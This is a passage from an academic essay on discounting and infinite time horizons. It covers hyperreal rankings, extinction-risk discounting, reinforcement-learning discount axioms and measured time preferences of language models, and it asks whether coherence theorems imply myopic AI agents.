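- **Strong Pareto.** Suppose that x is nowhere below y and is higher by g in period t. The discounted difference is then at least g times the (t − 1)th power of the discount factor, which is above g/2 once the factor is close enough to 1. So V(x) − V(y) is more than g/2, which is not infinitesimal.
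- **Finite anonymity.** Moving a reward between two fixed periods changes the discounted sum by an amount that goes to zero as the factor approaches 1. A finite reordering consists of finitely many such moves, so it changes V by an infinitesimal at most.
- **Stationarity.** A common first period multiplies V(x) − V(y) by β. A difference above a positive real number stays above half that number, an infinitesimal stays infinitesimal, and negative differences behave like positive ones. The ranking is therefore the same with or without the common period.

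The ranking is also separable, because common entries cancel. The table compares its values with the hyperreal sums. The last column leaves out infinitesimal differences.

| Stream | Sum if odd dates are large | Sum if even dates are large | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, ...) | ω | ω | ω |
| (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) | ω − 1 | ω − 1 | ω − 1 |
| (1, 0, 2, 0, 2, ...) | ω | ω − 1 | ω − 1/2 |
| (0, 2, 0, 2, 0, ...) | ω − 1 | ω | ω − 1/2 |
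| (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) | (ω + 1)/2 | ω/2 | ω/2 + 1/4 |
| (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) | (ω − 1)/2 | ω/2 | ω/2 − 1/4 |

In each row, V is the average of the two sums, following Ord's suggestion. The third and fourth streams tie, as stationarity requires.

The agent still needs an ultrafilter for streams whose discounted sums do not approach a limit. One is the stream w from the discussion of unranked pairs, whose discounted sum oscillates between 3/4 and 1. Each ultrafilter assigns w a value in that range, and the agent is indifferent between w and a single immediate reward of that size. An agent with gaps in its preferences could trade 0.9 for w and then w for 0.8, but this agent will refuse at least one of those trades.

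Diamond's theorem implies that the ranking is not continuous in the sup norm, and Basu and Mitra's theorem implies that no real-valued function represents it. Because the ranking depends on an ultrafilter that nobody can describe explicitly, it also has no explicit description, consistent with the results of Zame and Lauwers that rule one out.

### Why Koopmans' conclusion does not follow

This agent is stationary, separable and sensitive to the first period. It can compare all bounded streams and is indifferent to every finite reordering. Koopmans' derivation nevertheless seems to rule out patience, because if a constant stream of a has the value v(a), then (1 − β)v(a) = u(a), so β cannot equal 1.

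The equation still holds when β = 1 − 1/ω. It becomes v(a)/ω = u(a), so v(a) = ω × u(a). Every constant stream with positive utility therefore has infinite value, and higher utility gives a larger infinite value. If V took only real values, as Koopmans assumed, u(a) would have to be zero for an agent this patient.

Bleichrodt and colleagues did not assume a real-valued V, but they required each stream to be exactly as good as some constant stream. This agent violates that condition because a constant stream as good as (1, 0, 0, ...) would have to provide roughly 1/ω in every period, and no positive real utility level is that small.

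In a sense Koopmans was still right that the discount factor must be below 1. Swapping two consecutive outcomes so that the better one comes first raises V by a positive but infinitesimal amount, which the agent rounds to zero. Without this rounding, the agent would be infinitesimally impatient and would violate finite anonymity. Rounding causes no problems for any finite number of swaps, because their combined effect is still infinitesimal.

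Each reward in (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) comes one period earlier than its counterpart in (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). Swapping a single reward into the earlier period adds only an infinitesimal advantage, but infinitely many swaps add up to a difference of about 1/2, so the agent prefers the first stream, as Dutta's argument requires.

A patient agent can also lose more than an infinitesimal amount when a whole stream is delayed. Ord gives the example of (1, 2, 3, ...), whose delayed version (0, 1, 2, 3, ...) has a hyperreal sum lower by ω. The agent need not be impatient to consider the delayed stream worse. It equals the original stream with one unit taken from every period, so even weak Pareto requires that ranking.

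### Is the choice of ultrafilter too arbitrary?

Ord calls a complete ranking of this kind arbitrary and also "ineffable", because the agent cannot specify the ultrafilter it is supposed to use. Pivato replies that any reasonable complete ranking has this defect, given the theorems of Zame and Lauwers. That is true, but it supports accepting gaps in the ranking just as well as it supports accepting ultrafilters.

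A better defence is that the arbitrary choice of ultrafilter can be made to matter less. In the first ranking, the ultrafilter determines whether odd or even dates count, which affects simple repeating streams. In the second, it selects among discount factors close to 1 and gives no date special treatment. The choice makes no difference whenever the discounted difference between two streams has a finite or infinite limit as the discount factor approaches 1. By Jonsson and Voorneveld's theorem, this includes every pair whose difference eventually repeats.

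Such pairs may cover many practical decisions. The forum post *Big Advance in Infinite Ethics* reports a result by Adam Jonsson for Markov decision processes, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among finitely many options. According to the post, the limit of discounted sums can compare any two of the resulting streams. When chance plays no part, this is because an agent with finitely many possible situations and a fixed rule for each must eventually repeat itself. The rule must be fixed because an agent free to choose differently at every date could produce w.

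An older worry about ultrafilters comes from voting theory. Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann used them to describe which coalitions are decisive when there are infinitely many voters, and called a free ultrafilter an "invisible dictator". Pivato reports that Fleurbaey and Michel rejected the comparison because the large sets in a hyperreal sum determine where to stop adding, not which generations' interests prevail, and every generation before the stopping point counts equally.

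So, at least for bounded streams, an agent could have the preferences in the second ranking without contradiction and without favouring any date. But the ultrafilter gives a planner no more guidance than the limit of discounted sums does, because where the two differ, the planner cannot find out what the ultrafilter implies.

### Should a permanent gain outweigh any single loss?

Both rankings place a gain of 0.001 in every period above any finite gain in a single period. A generation would therefore have to accept a catastrophe if it made every later generation very slightly better off. This may seem to be a side effect of using infinite numbers, which make any permanent gain infinitely valuable.

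The conclusion that a permanent gain is worth the loss does not depend on infinite or infinitesimal numbers. Once the gains have offset the loss, every later period adds to the total, so even the utilitarian relation prefers the permanent gain. A larger loss only takes longer to offset. Someone who rejects this conclusion for an infinite future should also explain what is wrong with it when the future lasts a million periods.

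A patient agent can avoid this verdict with preferences that are neither separable nor stationary. Suppose the agent first compares streams by the value of their best rearrangement, as in the discussion of Diamond's theorem, and breaks ties with one of Svensson's complete rankings. These preferences satisfy strong Pareto and finite anonymity, and they rank a single reward of 1 above 0.001 forever, because the best rearrangements are worth 1 and 0.01. But the agent prefers (0.55, 0.55, 0, ...) to (1, 0, 0, ...), and adding a first period of 0.55 to both streams reverses that preference.

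The objection is harder to answer when outcomes are uncertain. Ord accepts that the theory is fanatical, meaning that any real probability of an infinitely valuable future, however small, outweighs every finite good. He points out that similar problems arise with large finite values, and suspects that the solution lies in limits on what morality demands. Choosing a small gain for every future generation over a large one for our own might be better but not required. This reply suits a planner who must ask some people to make sacrifices for others. It does not help a single agent, because a single agent needs to know what to prefer, not what morality may demand.

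In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked why such an agent should maximise expected utility, since the usual justification relies on a continuity axiom that hyperreal values violate. Ord replied that the axiom is plainly false if some outcomes are infinitely better than others, and that a version of expected utility with hyperreal values should still hold. But he was not sure what role the axiom plays in justifying expected values, so this part of the theory is unfinished.

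Infinite numbers also do not guarantee that a best plan exists. Pivato found what he calls a "Paradox of Eternal Deferral" in a model of a growing economy. The name also fits the earlier case of a single reward that grows with every period of waiting. There, the hyperreal sum gives each collection date its correct finite value, but no value is the highest.

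## Can a risk of extinction justify discounting without impatience?

Every stream so far has been certain to continue forever. Suppose instead that history may end. The first period is certain, and after each period there is a probability s that another follows, so period t arrives with probability sᵗ⁻¹. An agent who gives equal weight to every period that occurs values a history of T periods at x₁ + x₂ + ... + x_T, and counts the time after extinction as 0. A reward planned for period t adds to this total only if period t arrives, so the expected total is

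x₁ + sx₂ + s²x₃ + ...,

which is Koopmans' discounted sum with β = s.

The usual source for weighting utility by the probability of survival is Yaari's *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (1965). In *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, as here, the survival probabilities are the only source of discounting. An agent could also have a pure time preference, which Halevy's *Diminishing Impatience* (2005) points out enters the formula in the same way as the survival probabilities. Someone observing the agent's choices between dates sees only their combined effect.

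Other choices can distinguish them. With s = 0.9, the agent above is indifferent between a reward in the second period, if that period arrives, and a 90 per cent chance of the same reward now. An agent who also has a pure time preference would prefer the 90 per cent chance now.

The expected total is continuous in the sup norm. If no utility changes by more than ε, the expected total changes by at most ε/(1 − s), which is ε times the expected number of periods. This expected number replaces T in the fixed-horizon bound Tε.

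### A discount rate that can be mistaken

The Stern Review, a report on the economics of climate change led by Nicholas Stern, rejected pure time preference but discounted utility by 0.1 per cent a year for the risk of extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 10 per cent chance of dying out within a century, since 0.999¹⁰⁰ is about 0.905. Utility 200 years from now counts 82 per cent as much as utility today. *Once Upon a Time Preference* (Traeger 2012) recounts the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the Review's discounting explains why it put the damage from a tonne of carbon at ten times his own estimates.

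The rate expresses a belief, so evidence can count against it. Some critics consider a one-in-ten risk per century implausibly high. The rate also implies that humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving another 10,000 years. Better knowledge of asteroids or volcanoes is a reason to change s, but not to change a pure time preference.

The two kinds of discounting also differ when the agent can reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose each year brings a utility of 1 and the risk is 0.1 per cent a year. The future is worth about 1,000, and permanently halving the risk adds another 1,000. For an agent who also has a pure time preference of 0.1 per cent, the future is worth about 500 and halving the risk adds only 167. These figures depend on the zero point of utility, which was arbitrary in Koopmans' theory. If an ordinary year is worth only 0.01 more than not existing, halving the risk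 adds 10 instead of 1,000.

### Equal chances for people who may never live

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, argue that survival weights treat generations equally. They start from the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi's idea of judging social choices from the standpoint of someone with an equal chance of being each person. Equal chances are impossible with infinitely many people, because the probabilities must add up to one. They add up to infinity if each person has the same positive probability, and to zero if each has probability zero.

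Chichilnisky and colleagues' solution is to make the chance of being a given person proportional to the probability that the person's generation exists. If s = 0.9 and each generation has one person, the chances are 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on, which add up to 1. Dividing each chance by the probability that the generation exists always gives 0.1, so everyone has the same chance conditional on their generation's existence.

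In general, let σₜ be the probability that generation t exists and nₜ the number of people in it. The lottery exists exactly when

σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + ...

is finite, and this sum is the expected number of people who will ever live. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year but population grows by 1 per cent a year forever, the sum is infinite. Chichilnisky and colleagues also require each person's utility to lie between fixed bounds. Without an upper bound, a lottery that yields a utility of 2ⁿ with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3, ..., would have infinite expected value. Under both conditions, the expected total utility is finite for every plan, and it ranks all of them.

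The equity claim depends on adding utilities rather than averaging them. Suppose one first learned how long history lasts and then had an equal chance of being each person who lives. In the example, the chance of being the first person would be about 0.26 and the chance of being the second 0.16, or 0.17 after dividing by the 0.9 probability that the second person lives. The first person would still count for more, because in some histories nobody else lives.

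The resulting plans are also consistent over time. When date t arrives, the agent knows that history has lasted until then and divides every remaining survival probability by the same number, which leaves the ranking of the remaining options unchanged. Halevy proves that, however the risk of death changes over time, an agent who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule sticks to its plans exactly when its pure time preference is constant, which includes having no pure time preference.

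### Learning about the danger

So far the agent has known the risk. Suppose now that it believes the hazard, the rate at which extinction threatens, is a constant λ but does not know how large λ is. For a given λ, the probability of surviving for a time t is e^(−λt). If the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, the overall probability of survival is

∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) e^(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + kt),

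where the integral runs from 0 to infinity. Story, Moutoussis and Dolan (2016), in *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, credit the result to the biologist Peter Sozou, who published it in 1998. The formula is the hyperbolic discount function that psychologists fit to people's choices between earlier and later rewards.

The effective discount rate at time t is k/(1 + kt), which falls as t grows because surviving for a long time is evidence that the hazard is low. With k = 0.1 a year, the agent prefers 10 units now to 10.8 units in a year, which count for only 9.8. But it prefers 10.8 units in year 21, which count for 3.48 now, to 10 units in year 20, which count for 3.33. This reversal violates stationarity, but the agent will still prefer to wait for the 10.8 units if it reaches year 20, because its estimate of the hazard will have fallen from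 10 to 3.3 per cent a year and the 10.8 units will then count for about 10.5.

People who make such choices in experiments may therefore be consistent. Halevy observes that the experiments known in 2005 each took place on a single occasion, so none recorded whether anyone abandoned a plan. Participants may have suspected that a promised payment would never come.

The same uncertainty can make the expected total diverge. With k = 0.001, the agent is certain that history will end, since the survival probability 1/(1 + kt) goes to zero. But the expected number of years within the first N is about 1,000 × ln(1 + N/1,000), which is about 6,900 for a million years and 13,800 for a billion, and grows without limit. The expected duration is finite for each positive hazard, but the average over all hazards is infinite because of those close to zero.

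So the weight the agent gives to these tiny hazards matters a great deal. Halevy uses a broader family of beliefs, the gamma distributions, which have a shape parameter a. If the mean hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, the expected duration is 1,000 × a/(a − 1) years when a is above 1. This is 2,000 years for a = 2 and 11,000 years for a = 1.1. For a = 1, the exponential case, the expected duration is infinite. It is hard to see what evidence could settle the choice of a.

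Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern wrote in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* (2018), an earlier version of their argument, that the requirement of a finite expected population is "obviously satisfied" if population stabilises and extinction has some positive probability at distant dates. These assumptions do not guarantee a finite expected population. If the chances of extinction after successive periods are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, eventual extinction is certain, but the survival probabilities 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... have an infinite sum, so a stable population has an infinite expected total. The total would be finite if the risk in every period were above some fixed positive number.

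When the expected duration is infinite, the conflicts from the earlier theorems return even though history is certain to end. Suppose the agent satisfies strong Pareto and ranks plans that differ in finitely many periods by expected total. With k = 0.001, it prefers a gain of 0.001 in every year to a gain of 1 now, because the expected total of the yearly gains passes 1 after about 1,700 years. For a yearly gain of 0.0001 this takes 22 million years, but the expected total passes 1 eventually for any fixed yearly gain, however small. The agent therefore violates sup-norm continuity, just as an agent who compares running totals does.

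The agent also cannot have a real-valued score for plans if utility can take any value in an interval. For each level c, adding a fixed bonus to the first year of the plan that gives c every year makes a plan that is better than the original but worse than getting any higher level c′ every year. Each c would therefore need its own interval of scores, which is impossible for the same reason as in Basu and Mitra's proof.

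### Aversion to risk over the total

Traeger argues that a rational agent should have no pure time preference even if it never considers extinction. He assumes the standard axioms of expected utility, additive utility over certain plans, time consistency and a finite horizon, and then adds three conditions:

- **Strict intertemporal risk aversion.** Suppose the agent finds utilities of (1, 1) and (2, 0) equally good. It must prefer either of them to a coin toss between (2, 1) and (1, 0), which brings a total of 3 or 1.
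- **Risk stationarity.** The agent ranks gambles in the same way whenever it faces them.
- **Indifference to timing.** The agent does not care when it learns the outcome of a gamble if it cannot act on the information.

Together these conditions require β = 1. To see why, suppose that an agent with β = 0.5 is risk-averse in the form that risk stationarity requires, and values a gamble over utility z at

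−(1/ξ) ln E[e^(−ξz)], with ξ = 1,

where E is the expected value and ξ measures aversion to risk. A coin toss decides whether period 2 brings 0 or 2 units. If the toss takes place in period 2, it is worth 0.57 units then and 0.28 units in period 1. If it takes place in period 1, the agent faces discounted utilities of 0 or 1, a gamble worth 0.38. The agent would therefore pay almost 0.1 units to learn the result early, although it can do nothing with the information. Discounting has made the amounts at stake smaller, and the agent is less averse to small risks. It could remove the difference by using a smaller ξ in period 2, but then its attitude to risk would depend on the date. Only β = 1 avoids both problems.

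The argument fails if ξ = 0, because the agent then cares only about the expected total, and any β satisfies the other conditions. Traeger regards this as a knife-edge case, but Chichilnisky and colleagues defend it, since an equal chance of being each person leads to the expected total. The theorem therefore gives someone who maximises expected discounted utility no reason to stop discounting unless they also accept risk aversion over totals.

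The finite horizon is a further limitation. Traeger replies that a long enough finite horizon is sufficient, because the effects of a choice eventually become unforeseeable and a future common to two plans cancels out when they are compared. That seems right for many decisions, but not for those that affect the risk of extinction, because the effect of extinction does not fade.

Traeger's agent can still give later periods less weight if they are more uncertain. With ξ = 1, a period certain to bring 1 unit counts for 1. It counts for 0.88 if it brings 0.5 or 1.5 units with equal probability, and for 0.57 if it brings 0 or 2 with equal probability. A policy that makes the future more predictable restores some of this weight, but it could not do so if the discounting came from pure time preference.

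Risk aversion also amplifies the effect of extinction. Suppose the agent maximises the expected value of 1 − e^(−ξz), where z is the total utility of history. If each year brings utility u, delaying a small gain by one year multiplies its value by s × e^(−ξu), because later years occur only in longer histories, which already have higher totals. With s = 0.999 and ξu = 0.01, the effective discount rate is about 1.1 per cent a year instead of 0.1 per cent. But within any given history, the order of the years makes no difference.

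If utilities are never negative, this expected value is always between 0 and 1, so it exists even when the expected duration is infinite. But the agent gains little from a very long future. With ξu = 0.01, the first hundred years provide 63 per cent of the value of an endless history.

### A chance that history never ends

A risk in every period does not guarantee extinction. If the chances of extinction after successive periods are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of surviving the first n of these risks is (n + 2)/(2n + 2), which approaches 1/2 as n grows, so the probability that extinction never occurs is 1/2.

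However small the chance that history never ends, the agent needs a ranking of infinite streams for that case. Under the independence axiom of expected utility theory, this ranking does not depend on what would happen if history ended. It is therefore a ranking of infinite streams received with certainty, and all the impossibility theorems apply to it.

Chichilnisky and colleagues consider this case to connect extinction with Chichilnisky's earlier axioms against dictatorship of the present and of the future. They use the survival-weighted sum if history ends, and a weighted average of the stream's lim inf and lim sup if it does not. (The lim sup is the highest level that a stream keeps returning to or approaching.) With one person per period, an endless history that brings 1 in every period is worth 1, whereas two such periods followed by extinction are worth 2. Even if the limits are multiplied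 by a million, a million and one good periods followed by extinction are worth more than an endless good history. If the agent adds up finite histories without discounting, then whatever finite value an endless good history is given, a long enough finite one is worth more.

The risk-averse agent avoids this problem because it gives an endless good history the highest possible value, 1. But it gives the same value to a utility of 1 forever and a utility of 2 forever, so its ranking of endless streams violates weak Pareto.

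The risk of extinction therefore avoids the impossibility in some cases but not all. If the expected length of history is finite, an agent can rank all plans with bounded utilities by their expected total utility. These preferences are complete, continuous and sensitive to every improvement in a period that may arrive, and they give equal weight to every period that does arrive. An agent who cannot rule out an endless future, or for whom the expected length of history is infinite, still has to give up one of the axioms.

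## Do the theorems imply that AI agents will be short-sighted?

The theorems don't establish that advanced AI agents will be short-sighted, even if we grant that those agents will be coherent. The argument that they do starts from the claim that advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms of rationality, because agents that violate them lose out. Since the axioms imply impatience, it concludes that these systems will care little about the distant future. This would matter for safety, since a myopic system poses different risks from one that can scheme over long horizons, as Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues note in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026).

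### How small the impatience can be

Koopmans' theorem puts the discount factor below 1 but does not say how far below. With yearly periods and β = 0.999999, the weight of a year's utility falls to half after

ln 2 / (−ln β) ≈ 693,000 years.

This agent cares only 1 per cent less about a disaster in 10,000 years than about the same disaster now. It does neglect events 20 million years away, which get about two billionths of the present weight, but nobody would ordinarily call it short-sighted. Economists would still call it myopic, because every agent with a constant β below 1 is myopic in Brown and Lewis's sense.

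A discount factor also doesn't tell us how short-sighted an agent is unless we know how long a period lasts. A factor of 0.99 halves the weight of a reward after about 69 periods, which is about a minute if each period is a second and 69 years if each is a year. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that small changes to a factor near 1 have large effects. Raising the factor from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by 11 per cent.

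### What coherence requires

The usual reason to expect advanced agents to satisfy the axioms is that incoherent agents lose by their own standards. For instance, an agent with cyclic preferences may pay for each of a series of trades and end up with what it had at the start. This argument supports transitivity but gives little support to continuity. An agent that compares running totals will accept any single loss in exchange for a tiny permanent gain. A trader can take advantage of this, but the agent gets a stream that it prefers and has no reason to pay to go back.

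The argument does not establish stationarity either. The threat of loss supports only time consistency (called dynamic consistency in reinforcement learning), because an agent that ties its weights to calendar dates can violate stationarity and still keep its plans.

A patient agent may also have no best plan and postpone a growing reward forever, but the usual rationality axioms allow this. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023) proves that an agent may have no optimal policy even if its ranking is complete and transitive.

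The theorems do not force every agent to be impatient. An agent that cares about a fixed number of periods, even a billion years, can add up rewards without discounting and satisfy every axiom. An agent that leaves some pairs of streams unranked can be both stationary and neutral about timing, as the catching-up criterion shows, though its preferences cannot be continuous in the sup norm. However, designers cannot express such gaps in a reward function, because, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a reward function can encode only goals that rank every pair of outcomes. This does not settle whether a system trained on those rewards ends up with complete preferences.

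Current AI systems satisfy the axioms only partly. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models a portfolio task that measured their attitudes to risk. The models rejected options that were worse in every respect. But their preferences changed with the wording of the task, and they violated the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not change how an agent ranks the first two.

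### Axioms for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent's current state and action determine the reward and the probability of each next state. The agent maximises its expected total reward, discounted by a fixed factor γ, which corresponds to β. Designers traditionally set γ below 1 for tasks that never end and equal to 1 for tasks that end.

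*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh 2022), *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues 2022) and Pitis's paper all derive this factor from the axioms of expected utility plus assumptions about time.

| Source | Added axiom | Size of the factor |
|---|---|---|
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Memorylessness | Any positive number |
| Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh | Additivity | Exactly 1 |
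| Bowling and colleagues | Temporal γ-indifference | From 0 to 1, with 1 allowed |
| Pitis | Dynamic consistency | Any positive number |
| Pitis | Dynamic consistency and horizon continuity | Sometimes above 1, but with discounting in the long run |

Memorylessness says that a shared past does not affect how the agent ranks gambles over what comes next. It is Koopmans' stationarity applied to gambles over finite histories. As in the derivation of β, adding a common first step t can change only the unit and zero point of utility, so

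u(t followed by h) = r(t) + m(t) × u(h),

where h is any history that can follow t, r(t) is the reward for the step, and m(t) is a positive multiplier. Nothing keeps m(t) below 1.

According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, every goal amounts to maximising expected total reward. Bowling and colleagues studied when this holds. Under their axiom, putting step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by γ(t). If γ(t) = 1 and a coin toss decides between two histories, the agent does not mind which one t would delay. The axiom itself limits γ(t) to at most 1. Without that limit, it is equivalent to memorylessness, given expected utility.

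Koopmans had to exclude a discount factor of 1 because he assigned a real number to every infinite constant stream. Bowling and colleagues don't need to assign such numbers, since their axioms cover only finite histories. To compare two policies that run forever, they check whether, from some date on, one policy's expected total is always at least as high as the other's. When γ = 1, this is the catching-up criterion applied to expected totals, so it leaves the same kinds of pairs unranked.

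Pitis assigns a real utility to every endless policy, and dynamic consistency then yields a multiplier that may depend on the state and the action. The economists Meyer and Epstein had derived the same formula and argued that the multiplier cannot exceed 1. If some step had a larger multiplier, repeatedly adding that step to the start of a valuable history would raise the utility without limit, contradicting their assumption that utility is bounded. Pitis replies that many of these histories could never happen. For example, a chess program need not assign a value to a game in which White repeats the same opening pawn move forever.

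The long-run discounting comes from the horizon continuity axiom. If an agent follows one policy for n steps and then switches to another, the axiom requires the utility to approach that of never switching as n grows. An agent who ranks policies by their long-run average reward violates the axiom, because working for n days and then idling for ever has an average of 0 for every n, while working for ever has an average of 1. Pitis describes horizon continuity as a mild version of "impatience", so his long-run discounting rests on an axiom that already assumes some impatience. The axiom still permits γ = 1 at every step in tasks that end.

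The axioms also don't require the discount factor to be constant. Pitis imagines an agent that must walk forever along one of three cliff paths. It can jump down to a lower path but can't climb back up. The low path is worth 100, the middle one 0 and the high one 50. Given the values he assigns to the high path and to routes that change paths, any fixed γ below 1 would reverse the order of the low and middle paths. With a γ of 0.9, for example, the low path would be worth −30 and the middle one −20. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) also derived a factor that varies with the state and the action.

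### Training with a discount factor

The discount factor used in training need not match the trained agent's time preferences. Pitis proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy his axioms and it has an optimal policy, then for any discount factor 0 ≤ γ < 1, some reward function makes the same policy optimal.

Suppose a designer values a reward of 2 tomorrow above a reward of 1 today. An agent trained on those rewards with γ = 0.25 will take the 1, since the later reward counts for only 0.5. But the designer can also give a reward of 1.5 for waiting. Waiting is then worth 1.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 2, and the agent waits. With γ = 0, the designer would give a reward of 2 for waiting, and an agent that considers only its next reward would still act as if it looked ahead. The result guarantees only that the best policy is the same. An agent that fails to find this policy may rank the inferior ones wrongly,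 as in the cliff example.

The opposite mismatch is also possible. An agent trained with γ = 1 on tasks that last an hour never receives a reward for anything that happens after the hour ends, so we can infer little from its training about how it would treat the following century.

Designers may also want a system to serve people with different time preferences. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) argues that the rewards must then depend on the past. Suppose two people have yearly discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99, and the system gives them equal weight today. Although both discount the future, the more patient person's share of the combined weight grows with time, reaching 99 per cent for outcomes 50 years away. The system must keep track of how much time has passed, because returning to equal weights when that year arrives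 would overturn its plan.

### What language models choose

Researchers measure the time preferences of language models by asking them to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested models with sums of up to $1,000 and delays from one month to 50 years, and every model discounted more steeply than people do. More recent models look more patient.

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025. Each model chose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers asked each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time. They then found the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's answers. This rate ranged from 3.8 per cent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table gives the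 rates for some of the models.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 4.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.2% | 11.1% | 9.9% | 12.6% | 11.4% |

Newer models tended to answer more consistently. In a check with six models and 36 names for the user, the choice of model explained 97.9 per cent of the variation in the rates, and the user's name had no significant effect.

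These rates apply to money. They would imply short-sightedness if they applied to utility, since at 4.9 per cent a year the weight on future utility halves in about 14 years. But even a perfectly patient person who can earn 5 per cent on savings should take $100 now over $104 in a year. Gemini 3 Pro Preview once chose $100 now over $105 in a month, and it gave three reasons other than pure time preference: the usefulness of ready cash, the risk of never being paid, and the trouble of waiting for only $5.

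A model's answer may not express its own preference. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) quotes a model that was asked how it had chosen between 20 cents in four weeks and a smaller, earlier sum. The model replied that it had no preferences or use for money, and had estimated where a typical impatient human would switch between the two. Models' accounts of their own reasoning are not always reliable, but this one is plausible for a system trained on human writing.

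The evidence is mixed on whether models discount at a constant rate, as agents in Koopmans' theorem do. GPT-5's rates barely change with the delay. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 after one to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve, in which the discount rate falls over time, closely matched GPT-4o's choices. Such curves fitted larger models better than smaller ones, so greater capability moved these models away from stationarity. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no orderly discounting in most of the models it tested, including several that reason before answering.

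Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and fitted the answers to a hyperbolic discount curve with a daily rate k. The models' k was below 0.005, between a third and an eighth of the human value of about 0.013. At these rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now to a person and about $92 to a model with k = 0.003. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient.

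They also tested whether models take account of a deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. In some questions they needed the money within one to five years, so only the first option could help. In those cases Qwen3-4B, the small model at the centre of the study, chose the later option about half the time, depending mainly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones such as o3, GPT-5.4 and the Claude models chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. Picking the distant reward in such a case shows a failure to connect the delay with the goal rather than patience.

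Developers and users can also change these preferences. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a vector to Qwen3-4B's internal activations, which raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one about 3.4-fold. The reverse intervention made short-term answers more likely. An instruction is often enough. Fish and colleagues told 15 models that the user wanted decisions based on a particular interest rate, between 1 and 20 per cent, and the models chose accordingly at least 94 per cent of the time.
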